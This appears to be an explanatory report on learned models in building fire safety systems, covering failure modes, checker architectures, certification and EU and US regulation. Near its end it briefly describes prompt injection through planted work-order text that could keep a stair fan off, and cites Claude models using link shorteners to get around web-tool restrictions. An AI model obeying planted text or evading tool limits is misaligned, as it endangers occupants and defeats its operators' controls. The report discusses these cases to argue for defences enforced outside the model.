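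| Exit sign | Stay lit and point to a usable exit | People may not find the way out without it |

Even a safe position can carry risks. A fire-suppression gas valve that stays shut protects anyone in the room from the gas but lets a real fire grow.

### Damaged and blocked sensors

A control unit regularly checks that each addressable detector replies, and reports a fault if one doesn't. The cause could be a loose cable, or a fire could have destroyed the detector. The detector's last readings help to distinguish these causes, because a fire would normally raise the smoke or temperature reading first. A sensible rule would be to sound the alarm if a detector goes silent just after a sharp rise in either reading, and to report a fault otherwise. If the detector had already raised an alarm, the control unit should keep that alarm active after the detector burns.

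Dust usually changes a detector's reading over weeks, while smoke changes it much faster. Software can therefore correct for slow drift and report that the detector needs cleaning when the correction reaches a limit. A plastic cover that a painter forgot to remove is harder to find because the detector still responds and its reading looks normal. Staff may discover it only by looking at the detector or testing it with smoke.

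Software that combines readings from several sensors can miss a fire when some of those readings are missing. Suppose a nine-unit network averages fire probabilities, like Kazemi and McCann's, and sounds an alarm above 0.5. Every unit gives 0.6, but two then fail. If the software counts the failed units as zero, the average falls to 0.47 and no alarm sounds. The software should average only the units that are still reporting.

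A fault should appear on the panel and at the supervising station. Committee revisions for the 2025 edition of NFPA 72 (NFPA, 2023) require someone to notify the owner within eight hours when any part of the system is impaired. Eight hours is soon enough for one dusty detector, but if a whole floor loses detection, staff should start patrolling it within minutes.

### Lost power

The control unit can detect a loss of mains power at once, switch to its battery and report the fault. Fans usually need a generator or a second mains supply, because a battery that could run a 100-watt control unit for 24 hours would run a 15-kilowatt fan for less than ten minutes. Falling voltage can be more dangerous than a complete loss of power, as the fatal gas release in Idaho showed, so a controller should block release commands before low voltage makes its processor unreliable.

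The equipment that sends alarms out of the building also needs power, and many owners have replaced old telephone lines with devices that depend on the building's own supply. According to Security Sales & Integration, the 2025 edition of NFPA 72 requires shared communications equipment in the building to have 24 hours of standby power, or eight hours if the local authority approves a risk analysis. With eight hours, an empty office that loses power at 10 p.m. could be unable to report a fire after 6 a.m.

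### Slow networks and cloud outages

Latency is the delay before a message arrives, and jitter is the variation in that delay. Security Sales & Integration reports that the new edition requires equipment that transmits alarm signals to be compatible with set limits on both. If either causes a communications failure, a trouble signal must appear at the protected building. Staff there can then telephone the fire service themselves if a fire starts.

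A late message can be worse than a missing one. If a "corridor clear" reading arrives 20 seconds late, software may treat it as current unless the sensor has timestamped it. The receiver should discard old readings and report a fault when no fresh ones arrive.

The software should not report a fault too quickly. Suppose a sensor reports every second and 1% of its reports arrive late. If the software declared a failure after one late report, it would wrongly do so about six times in a ten-minute evacuation. If it waited for three late reports in a row, it would wrongly declare a failure in only about one evacuation in 1,700. These figures assume that delays are independent. Real congestion often delays several messages together, so the software would make this mistake more often.

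A cloud outage can cut off many buildings at once. Each control unit should store its own cause-and-effect matrix, so that the alarm still works when an outage cuts off a learned model's forecasts. The transmitter should switch to a route that avoids the failed provider. Operators at the supervising station may still struggle to keep up with the trouble signals. If 2,000 buildings lost the same service and each signal took two minutes to handle, five operators would need more than 13 hours to clear them. The station's software should group these signals into one incident and keep fire alarms at the top of the queue.

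### One computer or many signs

Dynamic exit signs depend less on a single computer if each sign can calculate which direction to show. Zhao and colleagues compared a central design with a decentralised one in 100 simulated fires in a virtual museum. In the central design, one computer read every sensor and controlled every sign. In the decentralised design, each sign stored a map of the building, read the sensors near it and sent its route to neighbouring signs.

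| | Central | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to update after a fire event | 0.001 seconds | 0.838 seconds |
| Longest time | 0.003 seconds | 1.788 seconds |
| Average time after one to five signs failed | Not measured | 1.306 seconds |
| Longest time after those failures | Not measured | 2.823 seconds |

The centralised and decentralised designs found the same routes. The decentralised signs were about a second slower, in which time a person walks roughly a metre. But they could find a new route after some of them failed, while the centralised design would have stopped working if its one computer failed.

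The simulations ran on a single PC, so the times exclude the delays of a real radio network in a burning building. The comparison also favours the decentralised signs, because the central computer had no backup and could not reroute people around a failed sign. A standby computer, and signs that confirmed each command, would remove much of that weakness. Decentralised signs also give an attacker more devices to target, and one compromised sign could pass a false route to its neighbours.

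### A fire unlike the training data

A learned model can fail even when every sensor and cable works. A model trained only on furniture fires will still output a forecast for a battery fire, and the forecast may look as precise as any other even if it is wrong. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, describes a similar limit. One model diagnosed faults in air-handling units with almost 100% accuracy on a standard test, but its developers had to retrain it separately for other kinds of equipment.

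Software can check whether current readings fall outside the range in the training data, but this would miss an unusual fire that produced ordinary readings in an unfamiliar combination. A more direct test is to compare each forecast with what happens next. If the model forecasts 40°C in a lobby a minute from now and the sensor then reads 75°C, the system should return to fixed logic. By then the system may have acted on a bad forecast for a minute, so designers could also have the model forecast ten seconds ahead, which would expose a large error sooner.

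The panel should show the incident commander that the forecasts have become unreliable. The fixed logic may not suit an unusual fire, so the commander may need to take manual control.

### Hostile commands

An attacker could silence an alarm, stop a fan or unlock a secure door. The 2022 edition of NFPA 72 called for cybersecurity protections, and the cybersecurity chapter in the 2025 edition specifies how to achieve them, according to the trade site TheBigRedGuide. The revisions require at least Level 1 security for internal wiring that does not use internet protocol, Level 2 for wireless links and internal networks that use it, and Level 3 for anything facing the internet. In the industrial standard behind these levels, Level 1 guards against accidental misuse and Level 3 against a skilled attacker.

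Owners must also list everyone with electronic access and, at least once a year, review the list and compare it with the access logs. An annual review alone is too slow, because someone dismissed in January might keep a working password until December. The committee's explanatory text warns that a disgruntled former employee could do significant damage if the owner does not promptly revoke their access. The owner should revoke access on the day a person leaves and use the annual review to find mistakes.

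If the control unit receives a command with invalid credentials, it should reject the command, cut the remote connection and keep running locally. The panel, the supervising station and whoever manages the building's network should receive a warning. A command sent with a stolen password is harder to recognise because it looks legitimate.

A one-way link avoids that problem by letting data out of the fire system and nothing in. NFPA 72 had used the term "barrier gateway" for such a link. The committee revising the code noted that this conflicted with the rules allowing remote resets and other commands, and broadened the term to include two-way gateways with other protections. This matches how owners use the equipment, but a two-way gateway is only as secure as its software. A learned model outside the control unit needs some way to send commands in, so the designer should restrict that path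 as much as possible.

Security updates can cause failures. TheBigRedGuide says that when one technician installs an update remotely, another needs to be in the building to keep the system in service and deal with any problems. The revisions also require manufacturers to tell owners when security updates for a product will end. Owners can then plan a replacement or disconnect the equipment from outside networks.

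### A model that proposes and a checker that can refuse

Designers can prepare for most of these failures by separating the choice of a command from the power to carry it out. Control engineers call one such arrangement a simplex architecture. In a building, it could work like this:

1. The learned model sends a proposed command every second, even if the command is "no change". Each message carries the time and a serial number, so that nobody can replay an old one.
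2. A small program called a checker, running on separate hardware, compares the command with limits that engineers have tested.
3. If the command is within the limits, the checker passes it to the equipment.
4. If the command breaks a limit, or no valid message arrives for three seconds, fixed logic takes over. The panel and the supervising station receive a trouble signal.
5. The model stays out of control until a person restores it.

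In the 20-zone building described earlier, the checker could accept only the configurations that inspectors had tried, and allow only one change between them before crews arrived. It could refuse to point an exit sign's arrow towards an exit whose own detector sensed smoke. It could also refuse commands based on too little data, for example when fewer than three-quarters of the sensors were reporting.

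When the fixed logic takes over from a crashed model, it should keep the last accepted setting unless a detector contradicts it. In the cable-shaft fire, suppose the model has correctly switched smoke extraction from the seventh floor to the sixth and then crashes. If the fixed logic started again from the first alarm, it would switch extraction back to the seventh floor and move smoke upwards. If the model has just broken a limit, the last setting is more doubtful because the model may already have been malfunctioning, so the panel should ask the commander to confirm the setting.

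The checker can fail too. If its signal stops, a relay should switch control to the fixed logic. The firefighters' panel should bypass the checker so that a checker fault cannot block a commander.

### Losing half the sensors

The choice of fallback could affect people in the earlier office, where a fire has started near the north corridor and the routing model has set the signs to point south. Each corridor has eight wireless sensors that report every second to that corridor's own receiver. People set off 120 seconds after ignition. At 130 seconds, the south receiver fails and the system loses half its data. At 140 seconds, thick smoke fills the north corridor.

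Zhao and colleagues designed their central system to treat a disconnected sensor as a fire in that area. The table compares that rule with one that treats the area as unknown. The comparison assumes that the system waits three seconds before declaring a failure, and it does not account for queues.

| Seconds after ignition | Lost sensors count as fire | Lost sensors count as unknown |
|---|---|---|
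| 130 | The south receiver fails | The south receiver fails |
| 133 | Both corridors now count as unsafe, so the signs return to their preset direction, north | The checker stops the model, and fixed logic keeps the signs pointing south |
| 134 | The panel reports a fault | The panel reports a fault, and a message asks the floor warden to look down the south corridor |
| 146 | People who turned back reach the office and head north into thick smoke | People are still walking south |
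| 180 | They are still in the smoke | The first people get out with an FED of 0.18 |
| 186 | They get out with an FED of about 0.88 | Others are still leaving |

Both groups get out at nearly the same time, but the people sent north take in almost five times the dose. Treating a sensor that stops reporting as a sign of danger is a sensible precaution when only one fails and another route is open, but it can close the only good route when half the network fails.

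All eight sensors in the south corridor stopped at the same moment after normal readings, which suggests a failed receiver rather than a fire destroying them one by one, though the corridor might still contain smoke. Anyone leaving the office after 140 seconds would receive a dose of 0.80 by going north. Going south would give 0.18 if the corridor was clear and 1.20 if it was as smoky as the north. South therefore has the lower expected dose unless the chance of thick smoke there is above about 61%.

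That chance grows as the last readings get older. With only one usable exit, the last of 100 people would get out about 240 seconds after ignition, so the signs would have to point south for nearly two minutes without fresh data. The designer could avoid most of this problem by connecting alternate sensors in each corridor to different receivers, so that losing one receiver would still leave four working sensors per corridor. If the sensors were five metres apart and smoke spread at half a metre a second, the wider gaps would delay detection by at most about ten seconds.

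### What the checker cannot catch

A command can be within every tested limit and still be wrong for the fire in progress. For example, extracting smoke from the seventh floor is an approved setting because it is correct when that floor is on fire. The checker would also allow it when the fire was on the sixth floor, unless it had separate evidence of where the fire was.

The checker also cannot detect when the model is failing to act. If the model sends "no change" every second while smoke spreads, its messages arrive on time and break no limit. If the model and the checker use the same detector, a dust cover over it can cause both to fail. Giving the checker its own sensor would help, as would alerting the commander when readings worsen for a minute and the model has proposed nothing.

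Engineers should set the checker's limits on the assumption that an attacker could take over the model and send the most harmful command those limits allow. For exit signs, that command might be an arrow to the slower of two clear exits, which people can survive. A command to release extinguishing gas could kill someone, so the checker should reject all such commands from the model.

### Language models in building control

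Some researchers have connected language models to building controls. In the most ambitious designs, the model is an agent that plans a task and carries it out through other software. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of language models in HVAC, published from 2023 to March 2026, and judged none of the systems ready for routine use. Only four studies reached the pilot stage. Two of them describe the same trial in a working office, where a language model chose heating and cooling settings for about seven and a half weeks and reduced energy use by 47.9%.

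None of the reviewed studies gave a language model unsupervised control of a high-risk function such as emergency ventilation. Errors in an office's temperature are easy to notice and correct, so the energy result is weak evidence of how a model would control smoke. Many of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Today's models are much more capable and may make fewer mistakes, but none of the studies showed that a model can run safety equipment in an occupied building.

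Slow responses and inconsistent recommendations are particular problems in a fire. Some of the agents took seconds to minutes to respond, while a person may have only about 15 seconds to benefit from a corrected exit sign. One optimisation system gave different recommendations when researchers ran it again. A checker can enforce a deadline and reject untested commands, but it cannot stop a system from giving different permitted recommendations on different runs.

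Language models also read text that other people have written. A work order might contain the sentence "keep the stair fan off until Friday", and an agent could still treat it as a command after the job had finished. An attacker could also plant such a sentence, which security researchers call prompt injection. Neubauer and colleagues recommend checking where text comes from, logging the model's inputs and outputs, and placing fixed safety limits and a fallback controller outside the model. They found that prototypes generally lacked these protections, although a few had begun to include them.

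*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with other American agencies and partners in six countries, covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment. It calls for training staff to troubleshoot the AI and avoid relying on it too much, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. Marcus Fowler, who runs the security company Darktrace Federal, told SC Media that the guidance urges caution about relying primarily on language models for safety decisions, because these models are unpredictable and hard to explain.

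Instructions to the model are not a sufficient limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models using link-shortening services to get around restrictions in a web tool, which is a reason to enforce a building's limits outside the model. An agent that explains alarms to staff can work from a read-only copy of the panel's data. If the agent has no connection that can send commands, neither its own mistake nor a planted instruction can make it move a damper.

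## How AI in fire safety systems is tested, approved and regulated

Owners cannot test a control unit's circuits or software themselves, so they rely on laboratories to test each product and on officials to check the finished installation. Both kinds of check were developed for hardware and fixed logic. They are less suited to a learned model, especially one that changes after laboratory testing.

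### What a product listing covers

A listing is a testing organisation's confirmation that a product meets a published standard. The standard for American control units is UL 864. The 11th edition, UL's *Control Units and Accessories for Fire Alarm Systems* (2024), covers units for fire alarms, smoke control, gas release and emergency messages. It excludes automatic detectors and the fans and dampers that a smoke control unit operates. An AI model that analyses camera images would therefore need testing under a different standard if it were built into a detector instead of a control unit.

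Many of the requirements in UL's *Standard for Control Units and Accessories for Fire Alarm Systems* concern whether the unit survives and keeps working. Early sections of the tenth edition (2014) cover enclosures, corrosion, grounding and overcurrent. The ninth edition cut the permitted alarm response time from 90 seconds to ten and tightened the rules on software integrity, according to the Society of Fire Protection Engineers' *Highlights of New and/or Revised Requirements in the Ninth Edition*. Intertek, a testing company, told its customers that UL added sections in 2020 on software that displays and controls alarms and smoke-control systems. Those sections apply to equipment at the protected building, so they may not cover a model that runs in a vendor's cloud.

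Smoke control equipment has its own listing category, UUKL, based on a supplement to UL 864. The trade article *UL Listing 864 UUKL, One Year Later* calls this listing a must-have for every control device in a smoke control system. The listing is evidence that the device can carry out smoke control commands, but not that a particular command suits the fire. In the cable-shaft example, a listed controller would follow its programming correctly and still extract smoke from the wrong floor.

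Europe uses EN 54, a family of standards with separate parts for control units, smoke detectors, power supplies and other equipment. To test smoke detectors under Part 7, a laboratory burns smouldering wood, glowing cotton, polyurethane foam and heptane, a liquid fuel, in a standard room, and the detectors have to respond to all four fires. Passing is reasonable evidence that a detector with a physical threshold will respond to other fires, because an engineer can estimate its response from the density of the smoke. But it is weak evidence for a learned model, because a developer could train the model on recordings of the same four fires in the same kind of room, and it might pass by recognising them.

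### When the model changes after approval

A listing applies to a particular design, including its software, so a manufacturer that changes the design may need a new evaluation. A new edition of the standard can also require one. Under Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2025), control units certified to the tenth edition of UL 864 needed a full evaluation to the 11th by 9 October 2026, or Intertek would withdraw their reports. In the earlier change to the tenth edition, by contrast, certified products kept their certification and had to meet the new requirements only if the manufacturer modified them after 3 December 2018, according to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* for that edition. That approach spares manufacturers a lot of testing, but it also discourages them from modifying their products. This is a problem for learned models, because a model that misses battery fires ought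 to be retrained.

A model that keeps learning after installation is even harder to approve. Suppose staff reset every alarm from a canteen kitchen, and the model learns to give kitchen smoke a lower score. Within weeks, the detector no longer behaves like the one the laboratory tested, and nobody has approved the change. The simple remedy is to freeze the model, record its version and treat every retrained version as a new product, although this delays improvements.

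Installers also have to retest after software changes. NFPA 72 distinguishes the manufacturer's "executive" software from the "site-specific" programming for one building. In an example from NFPA Journal (2021), a building adds three detectors, and the installer must test every function known to be affected, plus 10% of the other initiating devices, up to 50. Cunningham Security (2026), an alarm installer, gives the same rule for recent editions. After a change to executive software, installers must functionally test 10% of the system, including at least one device on each circuit, according to 2016 training slides from Fire Safety Consultants, Inc.

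These rules depend on someone knowing what a change affects. An engineer who adds three detectors can list the sirens, lifts and fans they trigger, but retraining a model can alter its response to anything. The sample may then be too small. If an update disabled six of a building's 600 detectors, a random test of 50 would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them. If the update made the model worse at telling steam from smoke, all 50 could pass, because technicians normally test whether a detector responds to smoke, not whether it ignores steam.

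The code's committee considered a separate class for cybersecurity updates. Its draft definition covered software that only protects against cyberattacks and "in no way affects" how the other software runs (NFPA, 2022), but the committee later deleted it (NFPA, 2023). A similar class for model updates would make little sense, because retraining is meant to change the model's decisions.

### Reliability levels and learned models

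IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, each level limits the average probability of failing when needed. The probability must be below one in ten at SIL 1, and the limit falls tenfold with each higher level. Industrial plants often specify a SIL for fire and gas systems, while ordinary building alarms usually follow EN 54 or UL 864. The two approaches overlap because, according to Intertek, the 11th edition of UL 864 contains functional safety requirements.

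For hardware that breaks at random, engineers can calculate the probability. If a hidden fault occurs at a rate λ and technicians test the equipment at intervals of T, a fault exists for half an interval on average before anyone finds it, so

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2.

With one hidden fault per 100 years and a yearly test, the average probability of failure on demand is 0.005, which is within SIL 2. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.0004, which is within SIL 3.

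Such a calculation does not work for a model's errors. If a model mistakes battery smoke for steam, the flaw has been there since training, and pressing the test button every month will not reveal it. IEC 61508 deals with design errors in ordinary software mainly by prescribing how people develop it, with written requirements, code reviews and tests that become stricter at higher SILs. Reviewers cannot check a neural network's parameters in this way. The standard's 2010 edition lists AI only once, as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against using it at SIL 2 and above.

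A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, goes further. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify, while no known set of methods provides enough assurance for Class III. The report also separates AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that can affect one only indirectly, or not at all. A camera model that can cancel an alarm would therefore need far stronger evidence than one that schedules detector cleaning. The report is guidance, so systems cannot be certified against it. In June 2026, ANSI said that a series on AI in functional safety from the joint ISO/IEC committee was still in development.

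### How many fires would be enough?

Suppose a model's true chance of missing a fire is p, and testers light n fires independently of each other. The probability that it detects every one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives

p ≈ 3/n.

To show that a model misses at most one fire in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 fires without a miss.

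| Level | Failure probability must be below | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Passing the tests would not be enough to earn a product the level, which also depends on its hardware and how its maker developed it. But judged by these numbers, most published results can prove little. Even a model that detected all 12 fires in Kazemi and McCann's recordings could, at 95% confidence, be missing up to 22% of such fires.

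A laboratory that burned four fires a day for 250 days a year would need three years to complete 3,000 test fires. One miss would raise the number needed to about 4,700, and if the developer retrained the model to fix it, the count would start again. Relying on real fires would take longer. If 10,000 buildings used the model and each had a fire every 20 years, 3,000 fires would take six years, and some missed fires would never be recorded. The fires must also resemble those the model will encounter in use, because results from 3,000 wastepaper bin fires would be almost no evidence that it could detect a lithium battery fire.

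A model that may only add alarms needs much less evidence. The owner mainly needs to know how often it gives false alarms, and each day of normal operation provides evidence of that. If 100 cameras run for 30 days without a false alarm, those 3,000 camera-days limit the rate to about one per 1,000 camera-days, provided the days are roughly independent. In a building with 100 cameras, that could still mean a false alarm every ten days. Showing that the building would have fewer than one a year would take about three years without a false alarm.

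### Do simulated fires count?

A computer can simulate 3,000 fires in far less time than a laboratory can burn them, and it can vary the fuel, the weather and which doors are open. Simulation is also the only practical way to test some functions, such as routing models like Safe Step, which NIST trained on simulated fires, because testers can't burn an occupied tower thousands of times.

The trouble is that a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. Let g be the share of real fires that the simulation represents badly, perhaps because someone has wedged open a door or a detector is full of dust. The overall failure rate is then

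(1 − g) × (failure rate in well-represented fires) + g × (failure rate in the rest).

If the simulations don't cover 2% of real fires and the model fails in half of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the target of one in 1,000. A million more successes in the same simulations would not lower that rate.

A failure in simulation is stronger evidence than a success. If a router sends people into smoke in a realistic simulation, the developer has found a fault that needs fixing. A success is only as reliable as the simulation, which testers can check against real burns. About 150 burns that all matched the simulation's predictions would show that g is at most 2%. Running that many is expensive but possible, while running 3,000 for every version of a model is impractical. The burns should include the real sensors and radio network, because a live system will have late and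 missing readings that a clean simulation leaves out.

An approval body could reasonably accept simulations on these terms for a router whose worst permitted error is sending people to the slower of two clear exits, but it should require much more evidence for a model whose error could release gas or cancel an alarm.

### Guidance for firefighters' equipment

*Artificial Intelligence in the Fire Service* (Sampl, Smith and colleagues, NIST SP 1500-29, June 2025) sets out considerations for AI in the electronic safety equipment that firefighters and support staff use, such as thermal cameras and monitors for breathing apparatus. A group of firefighters, manufacturers and researchers produced the guidance, which covers definitions, risk management and the development of standards. According to a summary of the publication, the risks it raises include poor data, worn sensors and the unpredictability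 of models that adapt.

Two of the contributors, Smith and Falkenstein-Smith, turned this into advice for fire departments in *AI risk management*. They suggest that more autonomous systems should get more scrutiny, and they rank life-safety tasks as the highest priority. They also point out that firefighters meet situations every day that no training data covered.

The publication does not set rules for buildings, but the hazards it describes also apply to them. Dust can degrade a ceiling detector much as heat can degrade a thermal camera. The ranking is less useful, because almost everything a building's systems do in a fire is a life-safety task. It would put an extra siren and a carbon dioxide release in the same top category, although only the gas release is irreversible. Autonomy is also a weak measure of risk. An ordinary alarm acts alone and is easy to test, while a display that only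 advises a guard can lead the guard to reset a real alarm. For buildings, the scheme needs, at a minimum, to account for whether anyone can undo the action in time.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the main law that specifically regulates AI systems. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The Act does not cover conventional control units, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

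The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties because standards and national approval arrangements were running late. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

The amendments also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", on which much of the classification depends. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience, performance optimisation and similar purposes do not qualify. The recitals in the official text, *Regulation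 (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), add that the provider determines the intended purpose.

A further paragraph limits the exclusion for optimisation, so that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that adjusts ventilation in a data centre to save electricity is excluded if the worst it can do is waste power. If it can also hold a smoke damper shut during a fire, it is probably a safety component, even if the vendor describes it as optimisation.

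Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The article does not require a person to approve each action beforehand, so an alarm that sounds at once can comply if someone can overrule it afterwards. For a fire model, stopping in a safe state should mean handing control to fixed logic, as in the fallback designs described earlier.

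### An office, a data centre and a dispatch centre

An office fire alarm that uses machine learning to analyse camera images has a safety function, but that alone does not make it high-risk under the EU AI Act. The alarm must also be covered by a law listed in Annex I, and that law must require an outside body to assess it. European law treats fire alarms as construction products. An outside body must certify them, but the Construction Products Regulation is not in Annex I, and the 2026 amendments did not add it.

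AI in fire safety systems could also be classed as high-risk through laws on other equipment. Annex I includes the law on radio equipment, which covers wireless detectors, but under a new paragraph, an outside assessment required solely for risks such as radio interference does not count towards high-risk status. Annex I also includes the law on lifts, so a model that serves as a safety component of a lift could be high-risk from August 2028. Machinery has moved to a part of the annex where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly, so those duties are unlikely to apply directly to a door-opening robot.

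A data-centre fire alarm can count as high-risk under a different provision of the Act, Annex III, point 2, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55 gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. The recital helps interpret the list but does not extend it, so an ordinary company's server room would not normally qualify.

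Dispatch tools have their own entry, Annex III, point 5(d), which covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priority. The entry does not use the term "safety component", so a vendor who sells call triage as an efficiency tool cannot rely on the exclusion for optimisation.

| System | Basis in the Act | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
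| Learned model in an office fire alarm | None | Normally no | – |
| Learned model controlling a cloud centre's fire alarm | Annex III, point 2 | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Model that ranks emergency calls | Annex III, point 5(d) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

Some dispatch software may still be exempt, because the Act excludes Annex III systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. Transcribing a call might qualify, but labelling it "kitchen fire" probably would not, because that classifies the call. A harder case is a model at a supervising station that decides which automatic alarms to pass on. No person has made an emergency call, and the station does not send the engines, but the model can prevent a dispatch by withholding an alarm. The purpose of point 5(d) suggests that such a model should be covered, but the wording is unclear.

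A system already in use when the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A fire service that installs triage software in November 2027 would therefore have until that date, while a private data centre that installs an alarm model in the same month might never have to comply if the model's design stays largely the same. Like the tenth edition of UL 864, this rule gives people a reason to leave a model unchanged. The Act handles systems that continue to learn better, because changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one.

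It is also odd that the same camera model could be classed as high-risk in a cloud centre with three technicians but not in a hotel with 400 sleeping guests. The Act covers the cloud centre partly because a failure there could disrupt services that many people use, which is a fair reason to include it but not to leave out the hotel. The best argument for leaving hotels out is that EN 54 and national fire rules already cover them. This is unconvincing because EN 54's four standard test fires don't test for the mistakes that learned models make. The Act's only requirement for the hotel's system is one that applies to all AI systems. Companies that provide or use them must support the AI literacy of the staff who operate them, but don't have to guarantee a particular level.

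High-risk status does not guarantee an outside test either. Providers of data-centre alarms and dispatch tools assess their own compliance with the Act. The alarms still need an EN 54 certificate from an outside body, but a dispatch tool may reach a control room without being examined by an independent laboratory.

### Local approval in the United States

The United States has no equivalent law for AI in building alarms. States and cities adopt model codes, often with changes, and a local official known as the authority having jurisdiction approves each installation. The codes also specify, for example, who may control smoke fans (International Building Code, section 909.16.3) and who may acknowledge alarms (NFPA 72, paragraph 26.6.3.2.1).

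Local approval can be demanding. New York City has kept a list of approved control panels with an expiry date for each. An acceptance checklist from the North Carolina Department of Administration calls for a matrix showing the control unit's response to every initiating device, and a printout from a test of all the devices. The checklist goes beyond the AI Act's requirements for an office alarm and involves testing in the actual building. But an installer could not supply such a matrix for a model that picks the exit or the smoke zone itself, and few local officials have the time or training to evaluate a neural network without one.

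Local officials can also move faster than a legislature. They may let a designer use some provisions of the 2025 edition of NFPA 72 before their state adopts it, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer. But neighbouring cities can reach opposite decisions about the same product on the same evidence, which a shared test would help prevent. UL 3115, an outline of investigation for AI-based products, covers where a system needs human oversight and how to manage the risks of wrong outputs, according to UL Solutions. An outline of investigation is less than a full standard, and this one applies to AI products in general, so it could not replace fire tests.

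NFPA 72 is under revision for 2028. Jose Rojas, an engineering director at the alarm company AFA Protective Systems, writes that the first-draft meetings focused more on intelligent systems and automation, but he names no proposal. The agenda for the testing and maintenance committee's meeting on 30 and 31 July 2025 has no separate item on AI (NFPA, 2025), although members of the public could have raised it in their proposals. By March 2026, other NFPA standards due for 2028 had reached their final first-draft ballots, according to HFM Magazine's *NFPA weekly update*. The most useful change to NFPA 72 would be a rule for retesting retrained models that does not depend on the installer knowing which functions the retraining has affected.
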